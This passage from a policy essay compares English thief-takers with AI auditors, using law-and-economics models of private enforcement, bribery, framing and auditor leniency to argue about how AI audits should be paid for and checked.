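Defenders of these suits reply that penalties are meant to prevent harm, so waiting for an injury defeats the purpose. The Illinois court made this argument in 2019, noting that people cannot change their fingerprints after somebody steals them. The argument applies even more strongly to catastrophic AI risks, where the injury might be thousands of deaths. Defenders also doubt that public officials will do enough, and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-software law partly supports this doubt.

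The reply is a good argument for penalties without proof of injury, but a weaker one for letting private lawyers profit from every technical breach. Illinois changed its law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person's fingerprint no longer multiply the penalty. Legislators could also require private plaintiffs to notify officials, and allow a lawsuit only if the officials do nothing within a few months.

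## Where thief-takers and AI auditors are alike and where they differ

Someone who wanted to use the thief-takers as a warning about private AI auditors could argue as follows:

1. Thief-takers were private people who made money by enforcing the law.
2. The way they earned that money caused abuses.
3. The abuses led the state to replace them with public police.
4. AI auditors resemble thief-takers in the ways that caused the abuses.
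5. Governments should therefore be cautious about relying on AI auditors.

The English cases support the first claim, although the largest payments came from the state and some thief-takers were also constables. They mostly support the claim that the pay caused abuses. The McDaniel gang framed Joshua Kidden for a share of £40, though trials without defence lawyers made this easier, and nobody knows how often thief-takers framed people. The claim about public police is weak, because the abuses explain the repeal of rewards in 1818 much better than they explain the new force of 1829. But the argument does not need that claim. If the pay caused serious abuses, they are a reason for caution whatever replaced the thief-takers.

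The argument depends on the resemblance between thief-takers and AI auditors. Both gather evidence for money, and both learn things officials don't know. Whether they would make the same mistakes depends on what each has to do to get paid. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, partly with England in mind.

### Paying the enforcer the whole fine

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, were worried about bribery. Suppose an official catches somebody who faces a $1,000 fine (the figures are invented):

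- If the official earns only a salary, any bribe of less than $1,000 leaves both of them better off.
- If the state pays him $300 for reporting the offence, a bribe between $300 and $1,000 still does.
- If he keeps the whole $1,000, the offender cannot offer him enough to stay quiet.

Becker and Stigler therefore proposed letting private people and firms investigate offences, prosecute them and keep the fines. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal costs. Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) points out that England had followed much the same pattern for centuries.

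The thief-taker system resembled the scheme Becker and Stigler proposed, with two important differences. A thief-taker whose case failed owed the accused nothing. The £40 reward was also too small to rule out bribes, because a thief facing the gallows would have paid far more to stay alive if he had the money. Becker and Stigler would have predicted something like Jonathan Wild's trade in protection.

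A reward can also be too large. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, show that when the reward exceeds the penalty, enforcers can profit by paying people to break the law. From 1744 anyone who handed over a beggar could collect ten shillings, while the beggar spent only a few days in a house of correction. Some beggars agreed to be caught for a share of the reward. Garoupa and Klerman say that this kind of collusion was not a problem with felonies, because the penalty always outweighed the reward. That is true of willing partners, since nobody would agree to hang for half of a £40 reward. But keeping the reward below the penalty does not stop enforcers who deceive people. Peter Kelly and John Ellis, whom the McDaniel gang lured into a robbery, didn't know that they were part of a scheme.

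Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, argue that a higher reward makes bribes less attractive but framing more attractive, so the best reward is a compromise. They add that framing also weakens deterrence. If an offender pays $1,000 on average and an innocent person pays $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it.

An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a weaker incentive than any of these enforcers to report a violation, because it earns nothing extra for doing so and may lose the client. Giving it a share of the fine would correct that, but would also give it the thief-taker's reason to invent violations.

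### Too much enforcement, or too little

Landes and Posner objected that private enforcers would catch too many offenders. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an offence causes $100 of harm. If the state caught every offender, a $100 fine would be about right. It can save money by catching only one in ten and fining those it catches $1,000, because offenders still expect to pay $100 on average. But private enforcers who keep the fines collect $1,000 for every offender they catch. They will spend up to that much to catch one, and new firms will join until no profit is left. They end up catching more than one in ten, and the high fine no longer saves anything.

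"Too much" here means wasting money catching guilty people. Landes and Posner treat separately enforcers who increase their supply of offenders by inventing crimes, accusing innocent people of real ones, talking people into offending, or waiting for an attempt to become a completed crime. John Waller invented robberies, the McDaniel gang talked two young men into committing one, and London officers allegedly left boys alone until they became burglars.

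Landes and Posner nevertheless thought that framing people would normally be unprofitable, because money is more effective when spent on proving the truth than on proving a lie. They admit in a footnote that this may not hold when the defendant is poor, as Kidden, a porter, and most of the other prisoners at the Old Bailey were. Their argument applies much better to a frontier developer, which can pay for a strong defence.

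They also warn that almost every rule forbids more than its makers intended. A policeman can ignore a trivial breach, but an enforcer who lives on fines will pursue it if he can win. The Illinois lawsuits over fingerprint scans are a good example.

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reaches the opposite conclusion for offences that cause very great harm. The state would want to deter almost everybody from committing them. If it succeeds, hardly anyone pays a fine, so private enforcers cannot cover their costs and leave the business. Larger fines will not keep them in business, because offenders cannot pay more than they own. Polinsky concludes that public enforcement is then better even if it costs much more. Bova and colleagues found something similar in their model of AI auditing, where auditors who depended on bounties stopped checking companies once the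 companies learned to behave well around them.

The two results are compatible because private enforcers may do too much about moderate harms and too little about enormous ones. A catastrophe caused by AI could easily cost more than the developer is worth, so Polinsky's result is more relevant to the worst risks. It is a reason not to rely mainly on bounties for protection against them. It has little bearing on auditors who receive a fee whatever they find, and their incentives need a separate calculation.

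### When a false charge pays

A dishonest thief-taker gains from a false charge when his expected share of the reward is larger than the expected cost of exposure. In this example, everything except the size of the rewards is invented:

- Four men frame a labourer for highway robbery and will split the £40 equally. They think the jury has an even chance of convicting him in full. Each man's share is £10, so on average he can expect £5.
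- Each would pay £100 to avoid the punishment for false accusation. He puts the chance of exposure at 2 per cent, so the expected cost is £2.

Each man gains £3 on average, and would break even if the chance of exposure rose to 5 per cent. When the Crown's extra £100 was available, each share would have been £35, and the men would have come out ahead at any chance of exposure below 17.5 per cent.

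If the labourer has a lawyer who cuts the chance of conviction to one in five, each man's expected share falls to £2 and he gains nothing on average. Becker and Stigler's rule about legal costs would also reduce the men's gain. If each man had to pay £4 after an acquittal, his average gain at even odds of conviction would fall from £3 to £1.

### When leniency pays

An auditor paid by a developer gains from leniency when the future fees it protects are larger than the expected cost of a missed violation. All the figures here are invented:

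- The developer's business is worth $10 million in future profit to the auditor. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, so leniency protects $4 million.
- If somebody discovered the missed violation and blamed the auditor, it would lose $30 million of other business. It puts the chance of this at 5 per cent, so the expected cost is $1.5 million.

Leniency is therefore worth $2.5 million to the auditor, who would break even if the chance of discovery were about 13 per cent. Suppose the government rechecked a random fifth of audits, as in the Gujarat experiment. If the rechecks found every missed violation, the chance of discovery would rise to 24 per cent and leniency would no longer pay. If they found only half, the chance would be 14.5 per cent, just above the break-even point.

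An auditor has more reason to be lenient if it also sells the developer other services. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies that sell a developer training data and also rate its models have a reason to design tests that suit their client. If our auditor had another $10 million of such business at stake on the same terms, leniency would protect $8 million. The break-even chance of discovery would then be about 27 per cent, but rechecking a fifth of audits, even perfectly, would provide at most a 20 per cent chance.

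The auditor doesn't factor in harm to the public, because it can lose only its own business. The developer doesn't have to offer a bribe, since the auditor already knows that the developer can replace it.

The thief-taker's calculation therefore errs towards wrongful findings, and the auditor's towards missed violations.

### The cases side by side

| Enforcer | Payer | What triggers payment | Likely error | Who notices the error | Who decides guilt |
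|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief-taker seeking a reward | The state | A full conviction | Wrongful finding | The accused | A jury |
| Thief-taker returning stolen goods | The owner, sometimes the thief | Return of the goods, or no arrest | Missed violation | Usually nobody | Nobody, because there is no trial |
| AI bounty hunter | The state, out of the fine | A proven violation | Wrongful finding | The accused developer | A court or public agency |
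| Auditor or IVO paid by the developer | The developer | Completing the audit, then being hired again | Missed violation | Perhaps nobody until harm occurs | The auditor gives an opinion, and officials or courts decide on penalties |
| Evaluator funded by donations | Donors | Grants, which depend partly on access to developers | Missed violation | Perhaps nobody until harm occurs | Nobody, because the report is only advice |

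An auditor paid by the developer has most in common with Wild's office for returning stolen goods, which left both the thief and the owner with no reason to complain. The comparison is unfair to auditors because Wild knowingly broke the law. It is also too generous to them, because Wild's thieves feared him, knowing he could have them hanged, whereas an auditor can be afraid of its client.

AI auditors therefore do resemble thief-takers, but the resemblance varies with how the auditors are paid. Stories about thief-takers framing men are good evidence about bounties, but little can be learned from them about audits that developers pay for.

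### Who would notice a missed risk

A man on trial for a robbery he did not commit knew the charge was false and had every reason to say so before a judge, a jury and the public. This did not save Kidden, but it gave others a chance to step in, as Joseph Cox did for Kelly and Ellis.

When an auditor misses a risk, nobody is in that position. The developer has the report it wanted, the auditor has its fee, and the people in danger do not know there is anything to protest about. The FRONTIER Act bill would let a developer respond to an IVO's harsh report, but would give the public no similar way to challenge a favourable one.

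Even when Wild protected a robber, the victims knew they had been robbed. An unsafe AI model may do no visible harm for years. By the time it does, the developer may have replaced it several times, and it may be impossible to say which audit should have found the fault. In the worst case, the harm would be too great to repair.

Landes and Posner use a similar difference to explain why private people enforce some laws and the state enforces others. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it. Tax evasion and failed attempts at crime often have no victim who knows about them, so somebody has to look for these offenses. A hidden flaw in an AI model is much more like tax evasion than like a broken contract.

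Having several enforcers can make it less useful to buy one off, if they all know about the same offence. According to Garoupa and Klerman, notorious offenders in early modern England sometimes refused to buy off an informer because another could still prosecute them. But AI developers show their confidential records to very few outsiders, so a developer that has satisfied its auditor has little to fear from another auditor. The developer's own employees are the people most likely to know if the audit was wrong.

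In early thirteenth-century England, victims settled about 40 per cent of their "appeals", an old form of private prosecution. Royal judges later began sending cases that victims had dropped to a jury anyway. Settlements became less common, because a deal with the victim no longer protected the offender. But the number of appeals also fell by more than half, since a victim who could not sell a settlement had little to gain by starting a case.

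A regulator could likewise examine companies that had passed their audits. This would probably deter auditors less than the judges deterred victims, because an honest auditor would still receive its fee.

When developers pay for their own audits, the main danger is missed violations. The English precedent is least informative about this danger because nobody counted the thieves whom thief-takers left alone.

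### Reputations and licences

One objection to the comparison is that AI auditors have professional reputations and, under some plans, would need government licences. The calculation above already includes reputation in the $30 million that the auditor would lose if somebody discovered its leniency. Losing a licence would add to that loss. If the total reached $100 million, a 5 per cent chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of $5 million, which is more than the $4 million that leniency protected, so the auditor would do better to be honest.

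The threat of losing a licence can deter an auditor who believes the government would find a mistake and revoke the licence. In England, holding an official position did little to stop corruption when enough money was at stake. George Vaughan organised burglaries for the rewards even though he had a police post to lose.

Reputation can also make enforcement worse. Polinsky and Shavell note that an enforcer who takes a bribe has a reason to honor the deal, so that other offenders will trust him and pay too. An auditor has a reputation among developers as well as the public, and a developer might choose one known for being easy to work with. Investors and insurers would want a stricter one, but they usually do not choose the auditor.

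### Few clients

Because there are few frontier developers, an auditor that lost one as a client would find it hard to replace. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in many countries, with a licence from each. These regulators would have more to lose from a scandal, but they would not gain many more frontier clients, because the same few companies operate almost everywhere.

Public checks are also easier because there are few companies to examine. London's magistrates could not have investigated every thief a thief-taker left alone, but a government could plausibly recheck some of the auditors' work on every frontier developer each year. Stein and colleagues likewise think public bodies may have to do more of the auditing if the risks stay high and uncertain and there are few developers and new models.

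### Whether public bodies would do better

Governments may not have enough experts to do this work. That is a serious problem and a reason to hire private experts, but not to let developers choose them. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise, and paying outside auditors with a mixture of public money and industry fees. An auditor appointed by a public body could be as expert as one the developer would have hired, without depending on the developer for its next contract. Stein and colleagues also advise public testers to build their skills by carrying out audits themselves.

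Officials can have bad incentives too. Landes and Posner observe that when only the state can enforce a law, officials can let their friends break it by not prosecuting them. They mention tax laws that officials enforced more harshly against political opponents, and rules that officials enforced against all but one competitor in a market. A private enforcer who earned money from every violation would have no reason to make such exceptions.

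The Crown's interests once made private enforcement worse. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes gave one person the sole right to inform against people who broke a particular law. Garoupa and Klerman argue that monarchs liked these monopolies because they brought in money. The monopolists became notorious for blackmail. Complaints about one, Sir Stephen Proctor, were so serious that James had to imprison him in the Tower of London. The House of Commons also refused James new taxes until he revoked the monopoly.

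A modern government might be lenient for other reasons. It might want its own country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or it might use their models in its armed forces. Its officials might hope to work for a developer one day. These motives are unrelated to audit fees, and moving the work to a public agency would not remove them. But a private auditor that fears losing a client and a public agency under political pressure will not always want to overlook the same things, so a developer would find it harder to win over both than either one.
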